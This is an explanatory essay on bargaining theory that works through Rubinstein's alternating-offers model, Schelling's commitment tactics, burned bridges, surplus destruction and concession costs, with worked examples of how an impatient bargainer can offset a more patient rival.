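# How Commitment Tactics Can Offset a Rival's Patience in Bargaining

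## Why patience gives bargaining power, and what a commitment is

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about how to share the gain. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a seller who would accept as little as £50,000 for her house and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. Any price between those limits leaves both better off. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain they have to divide.

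Economists have two well-known ideas about who gets the larger share in bargaining. One is that the side that minds delay less gets more. The other, which the American economist Thomas Schelling put forward in 1956, is that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Both ideas apply when an impatient bargainer looks for a way to offset a rival's patience. Whether people could use such tactics against AI agents is a newer question. It is pressing only if the agents are more patient than the people, which is an assumption.

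### Alternating offers

If both sides lost nothing by haggling, neither would have a reason to settle. In Muthoo's example, the buyer could insist on £51,000 for ever and the seller on £69,000. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, prove that when one side makes all the offers, there is no time limit, and neither side loses anything from delay, every division of the surplus is an equilibrium, and so is permanent disagreement.

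This changes when bargainers lose something by waiting. Models usually represent that loss with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next period. A bargainer with a factor of 0.90 regards 100 next period as worth 90 now. A higher factor means more patience, which can come from circumstances rather than temperament. Muthoo points out that poor people are often in a hurry because they need the money, and that a union with a large strike fund, or a firm with a full warehouse, can hold out longer. Before it took on the miners' union, Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal.

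Ingolf Ståhl analysed bargaining with a fixed number of rounds in 1972. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved the version with no last round, which became the standard model. Side 1 proposes a division, and side 2 accepts or refuses it. If side 2 refuses, a period passes and it makes a proposal. The sides keep taking turns until one accepts. Each side knows both discount factors and cares only about how much it gets and when.

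The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of plans such that, at every point the talks could reach, neither side would do better by departing from its plan. This rules out empty threats, so a side cannot influence its rival by threatening a refusal it would not carry out.

Let the surplus be 1 for the moment. Write x for the share side 1 keeps when it makes the proposal, and y for the share side 1 receives when side 2 makes it. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the least the responder would take. The responder, for its part, would take anything worth as much as refusing, waiting a period and proposing. With discount factors d1 and d2, that gives two indifference conditions:

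y = d1·x

1 − x = d2·(1 − y)

Under the first, side 1 is indifferent between y now and x next period. The second is the same condition for side 2. Putting the first into the second gives 1 − x = d2 − d1·d2·x, and so

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

This is the first proposer's share. The responder gets the rest and accepts at once.

The two conditions yield an equilibrium but don't show that it is the only one. Osborne and Rubinstein show this by bounding what side 1 could get. Let M be the most it could receive in any equilibrium in which it proposes first. As a responder it would accept anything above d1·M, so side 2 can always secure about 1 − d1·M when it proposes. Side 2 will therefore refuse an opening offer worth less than d2·(1 − d1·M), and M cannot exceed 1 − d2·(1 − d1·M). Solving for M gives the formula above as an upper limit, and a symmetric argument shows that it is also the lower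 limit. Vidal, in *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution*, gets the same equation by working backwards from the last round of a finite game and letting the number of rounds grow until two more rounds no longer change the proposer's claim.

### What patience is worth: an example

Suppose two sides are dividing a surplus of 100, and the impatient side has a discount factor of 0.90 while the patient side has 0.99. If the impatient side proposes first, it gets 0.01/0.109 of the surplus, or about 9.2, and the patient side gets 90.8. If the patient side proposes first, it gets 91.7 and the impatient side gets 8.3.

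The responder gains nothing by refusing either offer. If the patient side turns down 90.8, it can get 91.7 next period, which is worth 0.99 × 91.7, or 90.8, today. If the impatient side turns down 8.3, it can get 9.2 next period, which is worth 8.3 today.

The two sides agree in the first round, so neither actually waits. Delay affects the split only through what each would lose by refusing an offer. The impatient side would lose a tenth of its prospects, and the patient side a hundredth. If both sides had a factor of 0.99, the first proposer would receive about 50.3. The patient side instead gets about 91, roughly 41 more than an even half. That extra 41 is its patience advantage, the additional share that a bargainer gets because she loses less from delay than her rival does.

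Part of the result depends on who speaks first, which is why the impatient side has 9.2 in one case and 8.3 in the other. This part fades when offers follow each other quickly. In continuous time one replaces the factor by a discount rate r, where a lower rate means more patience and the factor over a short interval is close to 1 minus r times the length of the interval. As the interval shrinks, side 1's share tends to

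r2/(r1 + r2).

If the impatient side has a discount rate of 0.10 and the patient side has a rate of 0.01, the impatient side gets 0.01/0.11 of the surplus, or 9.1 percent, regardless of who makes the first offer. The split here depends only on the ratio of the rates, so it would not change if both sides became twice as patient.

The figure of 9.1 is a benchmark for bargainers who care only about amounts and dates, not a forecast of how people behave. Osborne and Rubinstein warn their students that most people do not play the simplest bargaining game, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as the theory predicts. Many proposers care about fairness and many responders reject insulting offers, so outcomes tend to lie between an even split and two-thirds to one-third.

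Another result in their notes bears directly on commitment. If delay makes a deal worth less and only one side may make offers, that side takes everything, even if it is very impatient. To see why, let M be the most the responder could hope for. The responder can only wait, which shrinks M to d·M, so the proposer never needs to offer more than d·M. M therefore cannot exceed d·M, and since d is below 1, M must be zero. In the running example, the impatient side would get 100 instead of 9.2.

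So patience helps a bargainer only if they can refuse an offer and then make a counteroffer that the other side will accept. Anything that hinders that counteroffer also reduces the value of patience.

### Schelling's claim

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), published a quarter of a century before Rubinstein's work, considers two sides facing a range of possible agreements, all of which both prefer to no agreement. At any point in the range, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other knows it. The first side therefore has no clear reason to insist on that point, and the other has no clear reason to believe the insistence. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. Since the two sides' preferences did not settle the outcome, he looked for an explanation in their tactics, especially those by which a bargainer permanently gives up some freedom of choice. His thesis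 was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His best-known example is again a house. It is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the papers. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and unless she refuses out of spite, she takes the money. The forfeit has to be large enough. If it were $3,000, the buyer would still pay up to $17,000, and a seller who worked this out would wait for that price.

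Rubinstein's model weakens the argument's premise. Once delay has a cost, bargaining settles on a particular division, which the formula gives. The patient side would rather accept 60 than lose the deal forever, but its rival cannot force that choice, because the patient side can refuse 60 and collect 91.7 one period later.

The thesis does not need the premise, though. The first indifference condition, y = d1·x, describes a side that is free to accept any offer worth as much to it as waiting. The impatient side receives 8.3 because the patient side knows that it would accept 8.3. If the impatient side could no longer accept so little, the condition would fail, and so would the division that follows from it. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) restates Schelling's point that a successful commitment to reject proposals may force concessions from an opponent who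 would otherwise have had the advantage.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a 1993 recollection, Schelling says he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, though he had not read the book itself, and then saw it continually in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the book decisively influenced later game theory, and that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the field's main builders, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether someone can make firm commitments.

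Formal models of the tactic took longer to appear. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, cite a 1992 survey that found modellers had largely not explored Schelling's view of bargaining, and add that this is no longer true. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, treats Schelling's view as a third approach to bargaining over time, alongside Rubinstein's alternating offers and the models of reputation. Dutta builds a game in which discount factors and the cost of backing down together determine the division.

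### What counts as a commitment

A commitment here is a visible step, taken before or during bargaining, that prevents a bargainer from conceding later or penalizes them for it. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, defines pre-commitment more narrowly as an explicit choice to restrict one's future action space, which excludes commitments that arise as a by-product of past actions. Muthoo mostly studies partial commitments, which a bargainer can revoke, but with a penalty. For example, union leaders who rouse their members before wage talks would lose face or office by settling low. The house buyer's bet is also a partial commitment, since he can still pay $17,000 and lose his $5,000.

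Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe what a commitment achieves. Courts used to ask which of two parties had the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. If one driver can see that the other can no longer brake in time, the first driver has that last chance and must give way. Similarly, a bargainer who commits to a position leaves the other side with the last chance to save the deal.

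A bluff is one of several familiar moves that resemble a commitment but work differently. It is a false statement, either about facts (the buyer understates his income) or about resolve (he says he will never go above $16,000 when he would). A bluff doesn't change the buyer's incentives, so if the seller calls it, the buyer still pays the higher price. Schelling observes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so his advice to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more is to make it true.

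A threat is a declaration that a harmful act, such as a strike, a lawsuit or a price war, will follow if the rival does not comply. In the cases that interested Schelling, the threatener would rather not carry out the act even after the rival has defied him, because by then it would hurt both of them and achieve nothing. He therefore needs a commitment, which is something that will make him carry it out. A bargainer can also make a commitment without threatening anything beyond the absence of a deal, as in the house buyer's bet.

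An outside option is an alternative to the deal, such as another buyer's firm offer. It improves what a bargainer can get elsewhere, whereas a commitment makes one of her own choices worse. An outside option helps her only if it is worth more than she would get from the deal anyway. If Muthoo's seller would get £60,000 from her buyer, a rival offer of £59,000 doesn't help her, because both know she would not take it. An offer of £62,000 raises the price, but only to £62,000. In the running example, an outside option worth 5 to the impatient side would leave its share at 8.3 or 9.2, while one worth 30 would raise it to about 30.

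The last of these moves, the plain final offer, is probably the most common and the weakest. If the impatient side demands 50 and announces that it will not bargain further, the patient side can refuse and offer 8.3 a period later. The impatient side will then accept, because holding out would bring at most 9.2 in the following period, which is worth 8.3 to it when the offer is made. The patient side can work this out beforehand, so it ignores the announcement and turns down 50 now for 91.7 next period, which is worth 90.8 to it now. If the impatient side really could not bargain any further, its demand would be a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in the theory a proposer with that power takes the whole surplus.

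### Conditions for a commitment to work

A commitment works only if the rival knows about it. Schelling calls a secret commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. If the house buyer makes his bet in secret, for example, the seller goes on asking $19,000. The buyer can no longer afford that price, so he loses a house that he could have bought with a gain of $1,000.

Seeing a commitment has little effect on the other side unless they also believe it. Schelling imagines a society where some people belong to a sect that regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When a member says "$16,000, cross my heart", the offer is final, but everyone treats an outsider's "$19,000" as haggling. The advantage goes entirely to the members, provided that each side knows who belongs to the sect. A delegate is in much the same position as a member if the other side can see that his instructions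 forbid him to go higher.

The rival must also be unable to undo the commitment. The buyer's bet is weak on this point because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release him, adding that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. If the third party agrees, the buyer and seller can again settle anywhere in the original price range. Schelling's remedy was to bet with many people, so that bringing them all to the table would cost too much. A promise to the rival herself wouldn't work, because she can release the buyer from it. Some rivals will also attack a commitment's wording. If an employer can show that a union's pledge about "productivity" is ambiguous, the union's leaders have a way to retreat, which weakens the pledge.

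Finally, the rival must not have committed already. In a society where everyone accepts the oath, the first firm offer settles the bargain. Schelling then supposes that the parties bargain by post. Each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and if their demands are incompatible, there is no sale. A party can then benefit from being unreachable by letter, as long as the rival knows it, because news of the rival's commitment cannot deter that party. Even a commitment made first can fail if it demands more than the other side can give.

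Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make commitments of this kind. Most methods are ambiguous, uncertain or only occasionally available. He concluded that, outside the imaginary society of oath-takers, the subject is mainly empirical: who can commit, how, and how sure they can be that the other side will understand.

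## Irrevocable demands and burned bridges

The simplest commitment to analyse is an irrevocable demand, in which one side permanently binds itself to accept no less than a stated share. Suppose that before the talks begin, the impatient side of the running example binds itself in this way to accept no less than 90 of the 100, and the patient side sees and believes the commitment.

If the talks have a last round and the impatient side offers 10 in it, the patient side accepts, because refusing would leave it with nothing. It also accepts 10 one round earlier, because refusing could bring it at most 10 in the last round, which is worth 9.9 at that point. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The patient side also accepts 10 if the talks have no last round, because it can never get more than 10, and 10 later is worth less than 10 now.

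The patient side's discount factor no longer affects its decision. Waiting a period for 10 would be worth 5 with a factor of 0.50 and 9.99 with a factor of 0.999, both less than 10. Because the impatient side can no longer accept 8.3 a period later, the patient side has nothing to gain by waiting, even though it still loses little by doing so.

The rival's patience still matters a little if the demand is only a minimum. When the impatient side makes the proposal, it can ask for 90.1, because the patient side would get 10 by refusing and counteroffering, which is worth 9.9 today. If the patient side had a discount factor of 0.50, the impatient side could ask for 95. The rival's patience therefore affects only how the two divide the 10 left after the minimum demand of 90.

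The same argument also supports a demand of 99, because 1 is still more than nothing. In practice, a bargainer might ask for less, since people often reject insulting offers. She may also be wrong about the size of the surplus. If it turns out to be 85, a demand for 90 ends in impasse, the permanent failure to agree, because she can no longer lower her demand.

### Commitments that last one round

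All of this assumes that the demand is permanent. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, study the other extreme, where commitments lapse after every round. At the start of each round, both sides simultaneously choose the smallest share they will accept, and each then sees the other's choice. One side proposes and the other responds. If they fail to agree, they choose new commitments and swap roles for the next round. This could happen when principals give their negotiators fresh limits before each meeting. Committing has a small cost that rises with the share a side commits to.

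When both players can commit, the responder has the advantage. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because without a commitment she can still make any offer that the responder would accept, and she avoids the cost. She therefore doesn't commit. The responder anticipates this and commits to the largest share that she would concede rather than let the round fail. If there is only one round and failure leaves both with nothing, he commits to the whole surplus and gets it, whereas in the ordinary take-it-or-leave-it game the proposer would get all of it.

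With many rounds, the proposer does have something to fall back on. Let the surplus be 1, let d be the discount factor that both sides share, and let R be the responder's share. If this round fails, the proposer will be the responder in the next one and will receive R, which is worth d·R now. Today's responder has to leave her that much and can demand the rest:

R = 1 − d·R, and so R = 1/(1 + d).

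The proposer's share approaches d/(1 + d), and the responder's 1/(1 + d), as the number of possible rounds grows and the cost of committing shrinks towards zero. These are Rubinstein's shares with the roles reversed, and the sides still agree at once. With a discount factor d of 0.90, the first proposer gets 47.4 of 100, compared with 52.6 without commitments.

Since both sides share one discount factor, the model contains no patience advantage for a commitment to remove. Miettinen and Perea say that the same analysis would work with unequal factors, and that they kept them equal for simplicity. The extension is short. Let R1 and R2 be what each side gets as responder, with negligible commitment costs. Then

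R1 = 1 − d2·R2

R2 = 1 − d1·R1

and solving for R1 gives (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2). This is the share that side 1 would get as first proposer in Rubinstein's model. In the running example, the impatient side would get 9.2 as responder and 8.3 as proposer, instead of the other way round. The patient side would keep essentially all of its advantage. So the reversal in the published model concerns who gains from the order of moves, and commitments of this kind, available to both sides, do nothing for an impatient bargainer.

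The result is very different if only the impatient side can commit and it can do so afresh in every round. Let M be the most the patient side could get when it proposes. If it lets the round fail, it becomes a responder with no commitment of its own, and the impatient side need offer it no more than d2·M, the value of waiting another round to propose again. That offer is worth d2·d2·M today, so the impatient side can commit to taking everything beyond that amount, and M cannot exceed it. Since d2 is below 1, M must be zero, and the impatient side takes the whole surplus. The same reasoning gives everything to a side with the sole right to make offers. Even a brief commitment can therefore be enough, provided that its maker can always renew it and the rival has no similar power.

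A brief commitment that the impatient side cannot renew gains it little. Suppose it can commit only in the opening round, and ordinary bargaining follows. If the patient side proposes first and the round fails, it will get 90.8 a period later, which is worth 89.9 now. The impatient side can therefore demand 10.1, compared with 8.3 without a commitment. The gain is small because the impatient side can delay agreement by at most one period, which barely reduces the patient side's payoff.

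Miettinen and Perea contrast their model with one that Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen published in 2008, in which a commitment outlasts the talks. There, a side that has demanded more than its rival will concede cannot settle for less even after negotiations break down, so the rival's alternative is zero and the best demand is the entire surplus. (If both sides make lasting demands of this kind, the demands are incompatible.)

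### How long a commitment has to last

Most real commitments last longer than one round but not forever. Laws change and leaders leave office, and a patient rival may wait for this to happen. The following simplified calculation, which does not come from the published models, gives a sense of how long a commitment would need to last.

With time measured in years and the earlier discount rates of 0.10 and 0.01, the patient side gets about 91 when there is no commitment. In this example, the impatient side has committed to a demand, and the commitment lapses at random at a rate of m per year, so it lasts 1/m years on average. Once it lapses, the impatient side cannot renew it, and the patient side gets its 91.

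Let V be what waiting is worth to the patient side, and r its discount rate. Over a year of waiting, it loses roughly r·V through delay and has a chance m of exchanging V for 91. The two balance when r·V = m·(91 − V), which gives

V = 91·m/(m + r).

The patient side accepts any share of at least V now and refuses anything smaller. If the commitment lasts ten years on average, m is 0.10 and V is about 83. The impatient side's share therefore rises only from 9 to 17, even though most negotiators would consider a ten-year commitment very strong. To get half of the surplus, it would need a commitment that lasts 82 years on average.

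| Average life of the commitment | Least the patient side accepts now | Most the impatient side can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90 | 10 |
| 10 years | 83 | 17 |
| 82 years | 50 | 50 |
| 810 years | 10 | 90 |

A fixed-term commitment would do somewhat better, since about 60 years would be enough for an even split. Random expiry requires a longer average term because some commitments end early, and those early endings are worth a lot to a side that is waiting.

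The patient side's discount factor doesn't affect the outcome when the demand is permanent, but it does when the commitment can lapse. The outcome then depends on how long the commitment lasts compared with how far ahead the patient side looks. If the patient side had a discount rate of 0.001, it would get 99 once the commitment lapsed, and the impatient side would need a commitment lasting about 980 years on average to get half.

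Demanding too much can leave the impatient side worse off than if it had made no commitment. Suppose it demands 50 under a commitment that lasts ten years on average. The patient side refuses and waits. When the commitment lapses, the impatient side gets its usual 9.1, but the delay makes that worth only about 4.5 to it at the outset.

These figures assume that the surplus will still exist decades later. That may be reasonable for a border dispute, but not for a house that someone else might buy. Suppose the opportunity has a 10 percent chance of disappearing each year. This adds 0.10 to both discount rates, which become 0.20 and 0.11, and the patient side's share without any commitment falls to about 65. A commitment lasting 2.6 years on average is then enough for an even split. Commitments of realistic length can therefore be effective against a patient rival when the opportunity is short-lived,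 but a rival that can wait safely will outlast most of them.

### What a burned bridge has to destroy

A burned bridge is an option that a bargainer has destroyed so that she cannot retreat. The name comes from war. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer flee, so its enemy must expect it to fight. The usual example is Hernán Cortés, who disabled his own ships on the coast of Mexico. *Credibility*, a set of course notes on a chapter by Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, lists him under one of eight ways to make a threat or promise believable. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, distinguishes methods that reduce one's own freedom of action from those that change one's future payoffs or the level of risk. Burning a bridge reduces freedom of action, whereas a bargainer who faces a penalty for conceding can still concede, but with a different payoff.

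Burning a bridge can be a more lasting commitment than signing a contract. Schelling observes that a contractual commitment, such as his house buyer's bet, usually creates what he calls a transfer cost, a forfeit that goes to someone else, whom the seller can pay to waive it. Destroying something creates a real cost that nobody receives, so the other side has no one to pay to undo the commitment.

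Some of Schelling's own examples are small measures that took away a person's power to give way and almost nothing else. Police departments gave officers numbered traffic tickets that could not be erased, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer give in to a threat. Yale barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from their students. Time locks on bank vaults protected bank staff in the same way.

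A bargainer who makes herself unable to accept a worse deal forces her rival to improve its offer. If she instead gives up her ability to walk away or to wait, she needs a deal more than before and her rival can offer her less. The military image of burning bridges can mislead her about which option to destroy, because an army retreats by leaving, while a bargainer retreats by accepting a worse deal.

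In the running example, suppose the impatient side shows its determination by making delay more painful for itself, as a union would if it gave away its strike fund before the talks. If this raises its discount rate from 0.10 to 0.20, its share falls from 9.1 to 4.8. It can still accept a low offer, and now has more reason to. Destroying an outside option worth 30 would also reduce its share, from about 30 back to 8.3 or 9.2.

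Schelling's house buyer could make a similar mistake. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. His claim that he will not pay more would then be true, but he would gain nothing by buying at that price. The bet lets him pay $16,000 for a house that is still worth $20,000 to him.

A bargainer can sometimes commit to a demand by selling her future profit for an upfront payment. Schelling describes a firm that has only one possible trading partner. The firm sells a third party the right to royalties on its output, and sets them so high that it can afford only the deal that gives it the entire joint profit. The trading partner has to accept that deal or do without. The firm then owes the profit in royalties, but the third party has already paid it nearly the same amount as a lump sum. As with the bet,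 the scheme fails if the partner can reach the third party and negotiate a release.

The rule that a bargainer should preserve her ability to wait has exceptions. Schelling borrows the term "coercive deficiency" from Arthur Smithies for the tactic of spending an annual budget so early in the year that the need for more money becomes irresistibly urgent. Delay then hurts the agency badly, but the tactic can succeed because those who control the money also suffer if the agency stops working, so they pay. It would fail against a rival who loses nothing from the other side's distress, such as the patient side in the running example, which loses only its own time.

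An outside option can also hurt the side that has it when the sides do not know each other's valuations. In Wickelgren, *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a seller does worse because she can stop bargaining and sell on the open market. Buyers who value the good less would normally show this by responding slowly, but her ability to leave limits how well they can do so. As a result, buyers who value it highly can no longer always accept her offer at once. The seller might gain by giving up the open market, but the gain would come from what delay reveals about the buyers, and she would remain as free to concede as before.

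### Destroying the surplus

A bargainer can also respond to a refusal by destroying something that the rival values. Economists call this money burning when it hurts the rival without damaging what the two are bargaining over. The standard case is a strike that costs a firm money every week. In models of surplus destruction, the thing to be divided shrinks, for example because workers who were denied a raise do their jobs less well. Both tactics leave the bargainer free to concede, but they counter the rival's patience directly by increasing what the rival loses with each refusal.

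Manzini (1999), in *Strategic bargaining with destructive power*, gives the clearest account of how this works. A union and a firm with the same discount factor take turns proposing how to divide the firm's profits. Whenever the firm refuses an offer, the union may destroy part of the profits before the firm makes its counteroffer. Suppose that each act of destruction leaves a fraction a of what was there before. If the firm expects the union to do this after every refusal, the union's share as first proposer is

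(1 − a·d)/(1 − a·d²).

Rubinstein's formula gives this result when the union's discount factor is d and the firm's is a·d, which is lower. If the firm refuses an offer, it now loses from both the delay and the damage, so it bargains as if it were less patient. It accepts the opening offer, and the union never has to destroy anything.

The same formula applies to the running example, where the two sides start with different discount factors. If the impatient side could be relied on to destroy about 9 percent of the remaining surplus after each refusal, the patient side's effective factor would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. The two sides would then be equally patient for practical purposes, and the impatient side would get 52.6 as first proposer instead of 9.2.

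The union may not be willing to do the damage, because it also reduces what the union can hope to receive. Manzini finds that a threat to do it a limited number of times fails. The last act of destruction would only leave less to divide, so the union would not carry it out, and the same reasoning then rules out each earlier act. The union must therefore be able to keep doing damage forever without using up the surplus. Each act must also be small enough compared with the gains the union expects from maintaining the threat. With a shared discount factor of 0.90, the harshest threat that meets this condition would destroy about 41 percent of the remaining profits each time and raise the union's share from 52.6 to 90 percent.

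Even then, the threat depends on what the firm expects. In Manzini's harming equilibrium, a union that once fails to do the damage gets only the ordinary division from then on, because the firm no longer expects any destruction. Without that loss, the union would always do better to hold back. The same game has a second equilibrium in which the union never destroys anything and the sides agree on Rubinstein's division. The theory does not determine which equilibrium will occur, so an impatient side that relies on destruction needs its rival to expect the harming one.

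In an earlier paper, *Strategic wage bargaining with destructive power* (Manzini, 1997), one side can commit in advance to damaging the surplus, and the equilibrium division is unique. The share of the side with this destructive power sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the discount factor increases. When both sides become more patient, the rival minds delay less, which lowers the share, but also gives more weight to future damage, which raises it. Manzini reports that in the limit of extreme patience on both sides, the side with the destructive power takes everything, however small the damage it can do each time.

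Without a commitment, if strategies can depend on the whole history of the talks, the sides can settle on any division between the two extremes, as long as each expects that a departure from it will trigger the extreme that is worse for whoever departed. They can also disagree for several rounds before settling. Manzini describes such a range of outcomes as standard in the literature on money burning and cites Avery and Zemsky (1994), *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining*, as a general treatment.

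Some of these outcomes waste part of the surplus. In *Bargaining with surplus destruction*, Busch, Shi and Wen (1998) let one side destroy surplus in an alternating-offers game where both sides know everything relevant about each other. They find equilibria in which agreement comes late or that side destroys surplus. The delay can remain substantial even as the time between offers approaches zero.

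## Demands that are costly to withdraw

A bargainer can usually withdraw a commitment if she is willing to bear the concession cost, which is the penalty for accepting less than she publicly demanded. Schelling's house buyer faced a fixed forfeit, but in most later models the penalty grows with the size of the concession.

### Where the costs come from

Bargainers often create these costs themselves, as union leaders do when they rouse their members before wage talks. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo, 2009) reprints a passage in which Schelling describes union leaders persuading members that negotiators who settle for much less than the demand must be incompetent. Schelling thought national governments did much the same when they made public statements that left them no room to concede.

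The side with more to lose by retreating has the advantage. Muthoo compares two governments in a territorial dispute. One rules without elections and loses almost nothing by backing down, while the other is a minority government in a strong democracy. The democratic government can expect the better deal because both know that it would find retreat harder. Dutta adds that conceding can also mean losing face, and thinks this may be the most widespread kind of loss from conceding. How much face a side loses depends on the social setting.

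Political scientists call the domestic penalty for backing down an audience cost. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who escalate a crisis in public and then retreat are punished at home, so the other side can learn something about their determination from a public threat. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) shows that a public commitment can also give a leader bargaining leverage when the other side has nothing left to learn. Both effects depend on voters punishing a retreat.

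The evidence that the public punishes leaders for backing down is mixed. Michael Tomz (2007) described imaginary crises to survey respondents, who thought worse of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) examined real crises and found little sign of this effect. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would tie their hands, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's earlier words. Both findings could be right, since a broken promise stands out in a short survey story but may matter much less amid the other events of a real crisis. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, drops the assumption that citizens always punish a broken commitment and models when they would do so.

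A rival who doubts the penalty for withdrawing a demand has little reason to give way. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, told his public that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour law. Two months later he signed a preliminary agreement that violated almost all of his "red lines". Tatur notes in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that most observers had never thought Greece very likely to stick to them.

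### One round of demands

The models of concession costs build on a game that John Nash published in 1953. Two sides name their demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the surplus, each side gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any exact division of the surplus is an equilibrium, so the game gives no reason to expect one split over another. If the surplus is 100 and the patient side is going to demand 91, the impatient side can do no better than demand 9. The same reasoning supports an even split, or 9 for the patient side and 91 for the impatient one.

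*Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining* (Muthoo, 1992) combined Nash's game with Rubinstein's in a model where bargainers could revoke their commitments at a cost. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) studied a single round in which each side partially commits to a share. If the two commitments are incompatible, the sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of their gains after subtracting each side's cost of accepting less than it demanded. Under certain assumptions about these costs, the game has only one equilibrium. A side's share in it rises with its marginal cost of revoking, the penalty for giving up one more unit.

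Linear costs make this easy to see. Let z1 and z2 be the two sides' shares, and let k1 and k2 be what each pays for every unit it concedes. A side that gives up one unit loses the unit and the penalty, or 1 + k in all. The equilibrium division is then

z1/z2 = (1 + k1)/(1 + k2).

With equal costs, the sides split the surplus evenly. If side 1's cost, k1, is 20 and side 2's cost, k2, is 2, they split it 21 to 3, so side 1 gets 87.5 out of 100.

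This version suits sides that are equally patient. For unequal patience, economists usually weight the product of gains in favour of the more patient side. Muthoo's paper does not cover the running example, but its weights would be 1 for the impatient side and 10 for the patient one, and the same calculation gives

z1/z2 = (1/10)·(1 + k1)/(1 + k2).

Without concession costs, the impatient side gets its usual 9.1 percent. If only the impatient side has a concession cost, that cost must be 9 for it to get half. If the patient side has a concession cost of 2, the impatient side needs a cost of 29 to get half.

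Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, drops the Nash solution and gives the two sides a simple choice instead. After making incompatible demands, each side either sticks to its own demand or accepts the other's offer and pays the concession cost. If both stick, the surplus is lost. A bargainer who demands a great deal in this game makes her rival's commitment stronger. The rival would gain so little by accepting that it loses almost nothing by sticking, while she still has a lot to lose if the talks fail. The rival can then raise its own demand slightly and force her to concede. This rules out the most extreme divisions, and what remains is the range

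k2/(1 + k1) ≤ z2/z1 ≤ (1 + k2)/k1.

For costs of 20 and 2, side 1 gets between 87 and 91. These figures are close to Muthoo's, but patience does not affect them, because a failed round ends the talks.

### Many rounds of demands

Dutta's later model, with an unlimited number of rounds, brings patience back in. Each round has the same three steps.

1. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for and the talks end.
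2. If the demands are incompatible, each side chooses, again at the same time, whether to stick or concede. A side that concedes gets whatever the other's demand leaves. It also pays its marginal concession cost on every unit by which the two demands together exceed the surplus.
3. If both stick, a period passes and they announce new demands. They may now ask for less than before without paying any penalty.

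In equilibrium, neither side incurs a concession cost, because a side that expected to concede would have done better to demand the smaller amount initially. The costs still affect the division because they determine whether either side could successfully demand more.

Suppose the sides expect to settle on shares z1 and z2, and side 2 considers demanding slightly more, z2 + e. The larger demand succeeds if side 1 would rather concede than wait a round and side 2 would rather wait than retreat.

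Conceding would cost side 1 the amount e plus a penalty of k1·e, and waiting would cost it (1 − d1)·z1. Side 1 therefore concedes if

e < (1 − d1)·z1/(1 + k1).

Retreating to its original share would cost side 2 a penalty of k2·e, and waiting would cost it (1 − d2)·z2. Side 2 therefore sticks if

e > (1 − d2)·z2/k2.

If some value of e satisfies both conditions, side 2 will ask for more, so the proposed division cannot be an equilibrium. The same test applies to side 1.

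In the running example, an even split cannot last if each side has a concession cost of 20. The impatient side would lose 5 by waiting a round, while the patient side would lose 0.5. If the patient side demands 50.1, the impatient side would lose 2.1 by conceding, which is less than it would lose by waiting. The patient side would lose 2 by retreating, so it prefers to wait. The impatient side knows this and concedes.

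If the patient side's concession cost is only 2, the same demand for 50.1 no longer works. Retreating from it would cost the patient side 0.2, less than the 0.5 it would lose by waiting, so the impatient side has no reason to expect the patient side to hold firm. A demand for 50.3 would be credible, since retreating from it would cost the patient side 0.6. But conceding to that demand would cost the impatient side 6.3, so it would rather wait too. No larger demand by the patient side succeeds, and the even split remains the outcome.

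### How much cost offsets how much patience

Applying the test to both sides gives the range of possible agreements:

[(1 − d1)/(1 − d2)]·k2/(1 + k1) ≤ z2/z1 ≤ [(1 − d1)/(1 − d2)]·(1 + k2)/k1.

As both concession costs grow very large while their ratio stays fixed, the 1s in the cost terms stop mattering and the two ends of the range meet. Only one division is left:

z2/z1 = [(1 − d1)/(1 − d2)]·(k2/k1).

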